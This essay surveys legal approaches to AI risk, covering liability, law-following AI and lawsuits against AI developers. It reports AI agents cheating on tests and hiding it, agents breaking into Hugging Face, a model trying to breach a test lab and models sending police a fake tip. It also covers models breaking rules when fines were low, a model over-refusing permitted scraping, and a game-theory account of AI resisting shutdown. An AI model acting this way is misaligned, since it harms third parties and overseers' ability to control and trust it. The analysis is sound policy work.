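Ball fears that strict liability would slow useful innovation, and Weil doubts it. This is mainly a question of fact, but neither essay estimates how much investment strict liability would deter. Values matter too, because somebody must bear the losses while the answer is unknown. Ball would mostly let businesses divide those losses by agreement, while Weil would protect people who never agreed to the risk.

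### Is extinction too speculative, or a distraction?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised both objections in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He did not think AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he warned that disproportionate attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms. His forecast may be out of date because AI was far less capable in 2017, but his warning about distraction doesn't depend on it.

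Dickinson argues more generally that governing new technology before its effects are known requires "speculative fear", which he calls "a poor substitute for reasoned response". He would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably caused harm. In his account, people feared printing, novels, radio and comic books, and society adapted to all of them. He also cites Cass Sunstein's warning that elected officials have strong incentives to respond to excessive public fear with laws they could not rationally justify.

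Bostrom's objection to managing existential risks by trial and error applies to this approach. When an early elevator fell, it injured the people inside, but engineers could study what had failed. None of the technologies on Dickinson's list could have killed everyone, so false alarms about them are weak evidence about extinction. Sunstein himself later argued in *Averting Catastrophe* that it can sometimes make sense for regulators to guard against the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophe.

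Sceptics can fairly respond that this reasoning would support expensive precautions against any disaster someone could imagine. Advocates need evidence that the danger is real, and the incidents of 2026 provide some. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible test. In these cases AI systems acted in ways their developers did not intend, so that part of the danger is no longer speculative. But the harm was small, and Porcaro describes the reported loss of data in the OpenAI case as "fairly benign". We also can't tell from these incidents how likely extinction is, and expert estimates differ enormously.

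The objection affects some proposals more than others. A court would have to take a view on the risk of extinction to calculate Weil's punitive damages, but not to apply SB 358 to a case of stolen identity.

Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from existing harm is partly a question of fact. Representative Lori Trahan has worked on both, sponsoring the FRONTIER Act on catastrophic risk and drafting the CLAIM Act to help injured people sue. But one legislator's record can't show that the two never compete, and a novel scheme of punitive damages would take up a lot of any committee's time. The disagreement is also about values, since someone could accept the most alarming forecasts and still think Congress should first deal with the claims of people already injured.

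## The case for building legal duties into AI systems

Liability and regulation act on people and companies. Other scholars want the law to shape how AI systems themselves behave, so that a system told to commit a crime would refuse. Two scholars would also give AI systems some legal rights, because they think this would make humans safer.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed proposal. It concerns future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would work loyally for its principal, the person giving it instructions, but would refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

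O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but avoids crime only when crime would be bad for its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. In one scenario, set in 2028, criminals tell an agent to extort people who have profited from cryptocurrency. It picks a 16-year-old whose $1,000 has grown to more than $100,000, makes fake pornographic images of him, and threatens to send them to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90% of his holding. A human accomplice might later testify in return for a lighter sentence. A henchman would have no such incentive, and its principals might be able to erase its memory.

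The proposal would leave lawsuits in place, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that suing the principal will be enough, especially when the principal is a government. They imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note and stops the medicine. The prisoner can't sue the state, which is immune, but he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he would have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, and the medical staff would be innocent because the agent had deceived them.

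A legislature could close this gap by waiving the state's immunity, but that would do little about the larger danger O'Keefe and colleagues describe, a coup. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI henchmen could replace them, and a successful coup might leave no independent court to hear a claim.

O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an AI agent in a high-stakes role, above all in government, to show beforehand that the agent follows the law. Their priority is the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they don't insist on perfect obedience to every statute. They accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

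### Duties without personhood

According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. Objects have neither rights nor duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the "legal actor". The law would recognise that an AI agent can act and would impose duties on it without giving it any rights.

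They point out that the law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since a small child has many rights but few duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a closer precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the law should apply duties that depend on a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. One option is a presumption like the one in Rhode Island's SB 358.

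Fines would not deter an agent that owns nothing, so the duty would matter mainly as a standard for developers to design for and officials to test against. The proposal therefore depends on agents that can work out what the law requires without consulting a lawyer at every step. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59.2% of the time. Later models are better, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5.

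### Three ways to use law in design

Law-following AI is part of a wider field that Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call "legal alignment". Their survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divides the research into three directions. They argue that AI companies mostly write the rules for their own models, with little public input, whereas elected legislatures make laws in public and courts settle disputes about what those laws mean.

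The first approach aims to make AI systems behave as the law requires. An agent building a website, for example, should not use copyrighted pictures without a licence. Engineers could give the agent tools for checking licences, and researchers could test whether it used them.

Another approach is to teach models lawyers' methods of interpretation. Suppose a model has instructions to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account from public information. The instructions don't settle whether the model should comply. A judge facing an unclear statute might look at similar cases and the statute's purpose, and developers could train a model on examples of that kind of reasoning.

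The remaining direction is to model an AI system's duties on existing legal relationships. An AI assistant that makes payments for its user resembles a human agent, who must stay within the authority granted, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear. Researchers could measure how often the assistant exceeds its authority in unfamiliar situations, and engineers could block certain payments until the user explicitly approves them.

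### Knowing the law and breaking it

A system can understand a rule and still ignore it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Each model had to buy printer toner under an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

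When the researchers told the models only that the regulation required a certified supplier, ten of the twelve complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. The fine equaled the saving from the cheaper supplier, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the law was cheaper on average, and the models that switched put the buyer's savings ahead of the law.

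Across all the experiments, which also included pressure from managers and colleagues, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. The models mentioned the regulation in their reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so ignorance explains few of them. These mentions would at least help a company that monitored its agents' reasoning. Neither standard benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a regulator would have to test each one.

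In a second experiment, *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six AI agents to scrape (automatically copy) the landing pages of 1,626 popular, real websites that prohibit scraping. With no further instructions, five of the agents almost never complied, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time. Agents often scraped a site even after looking up its rules.

| What the prompt added | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Kimi | Grok | Qwen |
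|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's rules and a strong legal warning | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 13.8% |
| An instruction to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Claude's 99.7% is less impressive given that, under the same instruction, it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that didn't prohibit scraping. It was probably reacting to the wording of the request. The 180 people who did a similar task complied about as often as the agents. Scraping a landing page is also a minor matter, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would help with a murder.

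Both experiments mostly judge the final choice. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test that follows each step a group of agents takes on a task that conflicts with rules drawn from texts such as the EU's data protection law. Law-following AI would need more tests of this kind, especially where the agent would benefit from committing a crime and had reason to think nobody would notice. Kolt and colleagues warn that training models to score well on such tests could inadvertently teach them to break the law in ways that are harder to detect.

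### Whose law, and how strictly?

A user in France might ask an agent running on a server in Virginia to publish allegations about someone in Brazil. The agent could follow the law of any of these places, or of the place where its developer is based. Kolt and colleagues list these options without choosing among them. Whoever made the choice, the agent would need to determine which law applied and consult an up-to-date database of that law.

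Even a single country's law can be vague. Kolt and colleagues reply that all rules in ordinary language have this problem, including those that AI companies write, and that law at least has established ways to resolve it. But an agent that must act within seconds can't wait for a court. When it is unsure what the law requires, it can guess or refuse, and refusing every time makes it less useful.

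Legal vagueness matters less for the worst harms, because mass murder is a crime everywhere. The harder problem is that an AI agent could contribute to a catastrophe through steps that each look lawful, such as ordering ordinary laboratory supplies. Some dangerous conduct may not be illegal at all. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe legal compliance as a minimum that other safety methods must build on.

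Strict obedience can also be harmful. Legislatures wrote many laws assuming that officials would enforce them only some of the time, and few people would want a self-driving car to obey the speed limit on the way to an emergency room. Kolt and colleagues also say that a well-designed system must not obey laws that support genocide or slavery. An exception for such laws seems unavoidable, but it gives the system, or its developer, some of the discretion that legal alignment was supposed to remove.

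### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) consider what the law could do if engineers fail to make AI systems share human goals. They mean systems that outperform people at most tasks and pursue goals of their own. Humans would want to switch such a system off, and it would have reason to resist because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. The prospect of resistance would give humans more reason to act first.

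This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the system attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1, rather than the 3 each would get if neither attacked.

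Salib and Goldstein argue that legal duties alone would not help. The AI system already expects humans to switch it off, so the threat of punishment would not deter it further. A right not to be switched off would also fail, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it. A peace treaty would be unenforceable, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue.

Their solution is to let AI systems make ordinary contracts. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. The systems would also need property rights, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to bring some tort claims, so nobody could force them into a contract with threats.

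If future trade is worth 5 to each side, each gets 8 from peace and still gets 4 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains any longer by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, because it gets 1 instead of 0. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side still needs a reason to trust the other.

The argument also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do $1,000 of research or $50 of bookkeeping in an hour. If it pays people $50 to do the bookkeeping, it frees an hour for research and comes out $950 ahead. The gain from trade could shrink if the system could cheaply copy itself to do the bookkeeping. Even a profitable trade might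 be worth less to a very powerful system than seizing human land and energy. The proposal therefore looks strongest while AI systems are too weak to be confident of winning a conflict with humans.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could help dangerous systems gain power, but they expect the incentive to trade to last a long time. They add that a system with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter it from buying weapons or improving its own abilities. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties without rights because they rely on training to make agents obey. Which approach is more promising depends largely on whether that training works.

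Contracts with AI systems also raise technical problems. A court would need to know which system had entered a contract, even after someone had copied or retrained it. Humans would need evidence of the system's goals and of whether the prospect of future trade would keep it from attacking. Researchers can't yet reliably audit a finished system's goals.

### Who takes the blame?

When an object causes harm today, courts normally look for a responsible person. If an AI system could own property and be sued, its developer might tell victims to sue the system instead. If the system had too few assets to pay damages, they would recover little. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries to limit their liability in a similar way.

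Law-following AI carries less of this risk, because its agents would own nothing and O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose to change existing liability rules. But an agent's good behaviour could still become a defence for its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the 2025 workshop discussed a proposal for the law to demand less care from a developer the more reasonably its AI system had behaved.

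Kolt and colleagues argue that designing a system to follow the law does not absolve its developer or user of responsibility. A statute could state this explicitly and let victims sue the company as well as the system. Victims would still need technical records showing which system acted, who deployed it and what instructions it received.

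## Does current law reach harm done by AI systems? The lawsuits so far

People who say an AI system injured them have only recently begun to sue in American courts. On 2 November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), which the law professor Edward Lee maintains, listed 12 suits. Six alleged that a chatbot was a defective product, and six alleged that an AI system had defamed someone. Four days later, plaintiffs filed seven more product liability suits against OpenAI, which brought the tracker's total to 19 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

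*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. Another 13 complaints followed on 13 and 14 October. Totals depend heavily on which suits are counted. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026), Lee's tracker also covers suits over a defendant's use of AI software, so its later totals aren't comparable with the first ones.

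Most of these suits concern harm to one person, far below the scale of catastrophic AI risk. They still matter because a court hearing claims after a catastrophe would look first at how earlier courts had treated similar companies.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and strict liability for a defective product.

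The company replied that its app was not a product, and older cases gave this argument some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who fell gravely ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the physical book as a product, but not the ideas in it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway divided Garcia's case in a similar way. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they arose from ideas or expression within it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI systems. But one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations, if proven, would support a claim.

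Her distinction could matter greatly for more serious harms. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, few people would call that expression. If a model gives a terrorist useful scientific advice, the developer could compare itself to the mushroom publisher, and the victims would have a stronger case if they sued over a missing safeguard rather than the advice.

Conway also let claims go ahead against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology for the app. That is encouraging for people injured by a product built on another company's model, since the company that sold the product may have little money to pay damages.

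### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Conway let the company invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Another judge could still decide that question in a developer's favour.

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of passing on what users post. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested the same in 2023, at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Supreme Court decided that case without settling the question. A chatbot that repeated a web page word for word would be a harder case.

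Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit, along with suits from several other families. As a result, no jury will decide in her case whether the app's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning.

### The ChatGPT cases

The cases against OpenAI may go further. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, they allege that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to keep users engaged, with features such as persistent memory and flattery. They also allege that it squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat Google to market. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

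The allegation about testing is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. A developer that cuts its tests short may miss a dangerous biological capability as easily as a harmful way of talking to teenagers. If the case reaches trial, the evidence could show how a leading developer decides that a model is ready for release.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced three more suits. One concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. The claims include negligence, product liability, invasion of privacy and encouragement of suicide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a fourth suit that the group filed the same week and a dozen earlier ones.

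Many of these cases belong to a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and the new ones should join it. California uses this procedure so that one judge can handle the common questions in similar cases before trial. A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect many plaintiffs at once and might eventually lead to an appeal. The litigation is still at an early stage, though, and it centres on GPT-4o, a model several generations old that OpenAI released in May 2024.

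### A claim that failed

One of the earlier defamation suits reached a judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI had warned users ChatGPT made mistakes, and that Walters had not shown what a more careful developer would have done.

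Walters argued that a prudent company would not release a system that invents damaging claims about people. The judge thought this would make OpenAI liable for operating ChatGPT at all, which would amount to strict liability. This reasoning supports Weil's prediction that courts in negligence cases will seldom question a decision to release a model, but only modestly, because defamation has special rules that protect speakers and Walters had suffered no measurable loss. A judge might be more willing to question the release of a model that had killed someone.

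### Victims who never used the product

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably be bystanders, so the closest test of how tort law would treat them is lawsuits by people who were not using the system. In April 2026 a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order. Her lawyers' filing, *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (Edelson PC, 2026), alleges that her former boyfriend stalked and harassed her for months while ChatGPT fuelled his delusions. He allegedly used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

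Tort law doesn't usually require people to control what someone else does. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires a psychotherapist to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. That exception may not apply to OpenAI, which was not a therapist to Doe's former boyfriend. But Doe could argue that she doesn't need it, because ChatGPT allegedly helped write the reports, so OpenAI did more than fail to intervene.

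She would also have to address his role in the harm. Courts sometimes find that a third person's deliberate wrong breaks the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. They are less likely to do so if the wrong was foreseeable, so warnings about a particular user, or test results showing that a model readily assists stalkers, could be important evidence. The same issue would arise if a terrorist used a model to plan an attack.

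On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company.

### The states' suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for advertising its products as safe when it knew of serious dangers. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

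State attorneys general can generally enforce consumer protection laws without an injured plaintiff, so their cases could reach risky behaviour earlier than a tort claim would. A false advertising claim still depends on what the company told the public, so a developer that promised less about safety would be harder to sue on that ground. Including Florida's case, nine state courts will consider similar claims, and they may disagree.

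The new complaints also describe "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa went further than the others with a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already led a group of 15 state attorneys general who told OpenAI in August to keep everything relating to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

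### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for it. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 eventually took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He described the break-in as an offshoot of that effort.

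Hugging Face could sue for negligence, as could the owners of the machines in van der Merwe and colleagues' story of the escaped worm. Its case would be simpler than those of most victims of AI because OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and set up the test, so Hugging Face would not have to argue about whether the developer or a customer was to blame.

A company hacked because of careless AI testing might be unable to recover its losses under either negligence law or the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company would pay for investigators and repairs and lose working time, but courts may class those costs as purely economic and refuse to award them for negligence. The Act lets victims recover many such costs, but it requires intentional access and expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

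### The lawsuit over the break-in

On 29 September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. It alleges that the break-in violated California's computer-access law, and it wants an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI acknowledged that the incident was serious but called the suit "completely without merit", according to a WIRED report that Liu cites. As of early October, the court had not ruled.

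Seeking an injunction rather than compensation makes sense for LASST, because California's law lets the owner or lessee of a computer claim compensation for damage or loss, and LASST is neither. It may need a second statute even to ask for an injunction, most likely the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows someone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice to have a court stop the practice, but not to collect damages. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation could meet the loss requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, so LASST might qualify through its own work on AI.

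An injunction would also suit LASST's aims better than money. Damages for one fairly harmless break-in would be trivial to OpenAI, but if a court ordered the company to keep its agents out of other people's computers, each new intrusion could put it in contempt. However, judges dislike orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, and OpenAI could argue that this is one. LASST would have a better chance if it could name specific controls for the court to require, and AI security researchers could help it do so.

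Even then, the defendant's state of mind would be an issue. The computer-access law covers a person who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, so OpenAI can argue that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. California's AB 316 bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes the statute as part of a trend against accepting "AI did it" as a complete defence. But removing that defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

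### Suing over a danger to everyone

LASST could point to a break-in that had already happened. Tam Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, had earlier sued to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it introduced safety measures. The suit claimed, among other things, that OpenAI's systems were defectively designed and a public nuisance. Hunt's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, mentions threats to Hawaii's jobs and cultural knowledge.

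A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs to sue. The judge found that Hunt had not shown a concrete injury of his own and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a special stake (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). The judge let him rewrite every claim except one, which relied on a doctrine that applies to governments, not private companies.

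Federal standing rules are a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a federal court to act on catastrophic AI risk before a disaster. The Supreme Court has said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and a small chance of catastrophe does not meet that test. Because everyone shares the danger, it is also hard for any one person to show a particular stake. Better risk estimates might make the danger more credible to a judge, but they would not solve either problem unless the danger was close to certain. State courts can set their own rules on standing, so LASST has a route in California that would probably be closed to it in federal court.

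### The Senate hearing

The day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Three of the five panelists came from groups that study AI: Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Altman declined an invitation.

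Ohm thought state negligence and product liability law might apply to the Hugging Face incident, as might federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he praised judge-made law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He still wanted Congress to act, because courts working case by case would produce years of confusing decisions.

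He was more worried about criminal law, because the people who wrote its intent requirements had human beings in mind. A company normally commits a crime through an employee whose state of mind the court can attribute to it, but an AI agent is not an employee, and perhaps no employee wanted the break-in. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, Eastland reports, but prosecutors would face this problem whenever nobody had told the agent to break the law. The problem also applies to false reports, which are typically a crime only if the person making them knows they are false. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, according to Stanciuc.

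Negligence claims don't require intent, but Ohm still asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This proposal is much narrower than Weil's. It would cover most catastrophic harms, but it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position unless Congress counted a popular host of AI models as critical infrastructure.

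The technical witnesses spoke mainly about testing and monitoring, which would also affect what evidence a court could obtain. Hobbhahn wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable by people. When asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret, he answered "minus 12 months", meaning it had already happened. Researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully follow. If an agent's written reasoning is the best record of why it broke into a system, a court may have little other evidence of its reasons once people can't read that record.

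Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many incidents never become public. Ohm pointed out that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). California's SB 53 does require reports of some serious incidents, so the gap is mostly federal.

### The bills in Congress

Hawley summed up his view at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". With Senator Chris Murphy, he introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that both developers and operators of AI agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill is less strict than Hawley's summary because a developer would be liable only if it knew,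 or should have known, that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

In a case like the Hugging Face incident, the bill would make intent much less important. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, so it could hardly claim not to know that they might be able to hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also close the gap between hacking law and negligence by letting victims recover for carelessness under a law that already covers the costs of a break-in. But it deals only with hacking, so it would not help anyone whom an AI system injured in another way.

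Representative Lori Trahan's draft covers more. According to Targeted News Service, it is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, and dates from 7 October. The developer of an agent that harmed third parties would be liable even if it had been careful, so those harmed would not have to identify a missing safeguard. Trahan published it as a discussion draft to invite comments before introducing a bill.

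The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* announced the AI LEAD Act, an older proposal that would settle the argument over whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would also create a federal right to sue over them.

| Bill | Harm it covers | Who could be liable | What would decide a developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
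| AI LEAD Act | Harm caused by an AI system | Developers, and deployers who substantially change or misuse the system | Product liability rules |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators | Whether it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Harm caused by AI agents | Developers | Whether its agent caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care |

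Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. At the hearing, most of the other Republicans were more concerned about falling behind China. But Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes support from both parties for making developers and users liable. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

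### Gaps in court and gaps on paper

A federal court will not consider a general danger from AI at the request of someone AI has not yet injured. That rule stopped Hunt, and it is the clearest gap to appear in an actual case so far. Tort law is meant to work that way, and none of the three liability bills is reported to change it. The Walters ruling suggests another possible gap, because the judge would not treat releasing an unreliable system as careless in itself, but a single defamation case is weak evidence.

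Ohm and other experts predict that intent will be a problem, which follows fairly directly from the wording of the hacking laws, but no court has tested this yet. LASST's suit may provide the first test, although a court could dismiss it for lack of standing without ruling on intent.

Before these lawsuits, LawAI said in a statement to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, that existing law would do too little to deter criminals from misusing AI. The Doe and Florida cases could show whether developers have to pay when a user harms other people with their product. If the plaintiffs win, LawAI's prediction will look too pessimistic, at least for misuse that the developer had reason to expect.

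Weil's main prediction is that victims will get nothing when a developer has taken reasonable care and its system hurts them anyway. None of the chatbot injury cases tests this, because the plaintiffs all accuse the company of carelessness or a defective design. They can cite many faults, including missing age checks and rushed safety tests. As developers fix the obvious faults, later plaintiffs will find it harder to name a precaution the company should have taken.

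## What counts as reasonable care in building a model?

In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the developer took the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, not whether the AI model was safe. The best-known way of making that judgement comes from United States v. Carroll Towing Co., a dispute over a barge.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Its owner had left nobody on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether that was negligent. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). If B is less than P × L, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent. Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

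Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison should use the reduction in probability:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

P₀ is the chance of the loss without the precaution and P₁ is the chance with it. Suppose a safety test would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 0.3% to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points makes the test worth up to $2 million. A developer that refuses to run the test is careless if it costs $500,000, but not if it costs $5 million.

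A court can apply the formula to each extra step a developer might have taken. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing among three safety regimes. If it adopts none of them, it has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost over the previous step | Extra expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
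| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step is worth its cost, so a reasonable developer would adopt the comprehensive regime. This holds even though Ramakrishnan's developer has only $5 billion, because the formula includes the whole loss, not just the part the company could pay.

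The arithmetic is just as simple for extinction, but the inputs are harder to estimate. If extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, a delay that cut the risk by one in 100 million would be worth about $800 million, and a developer that could delay for $400 million should wait. If the delay cut the risk by only one in a billion, it would be worth $80 million, and the developer could release the model at once. Nobody can observe either probability, so two honest experts could give the jury opposite answers about whether the developer should have waited.

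The cost of a delay is also debatable. If customers buy from a competitor in the meantime, society loses less than the developer loses in sales. But if the competitor is less careful, the delay may not make anyone safer.

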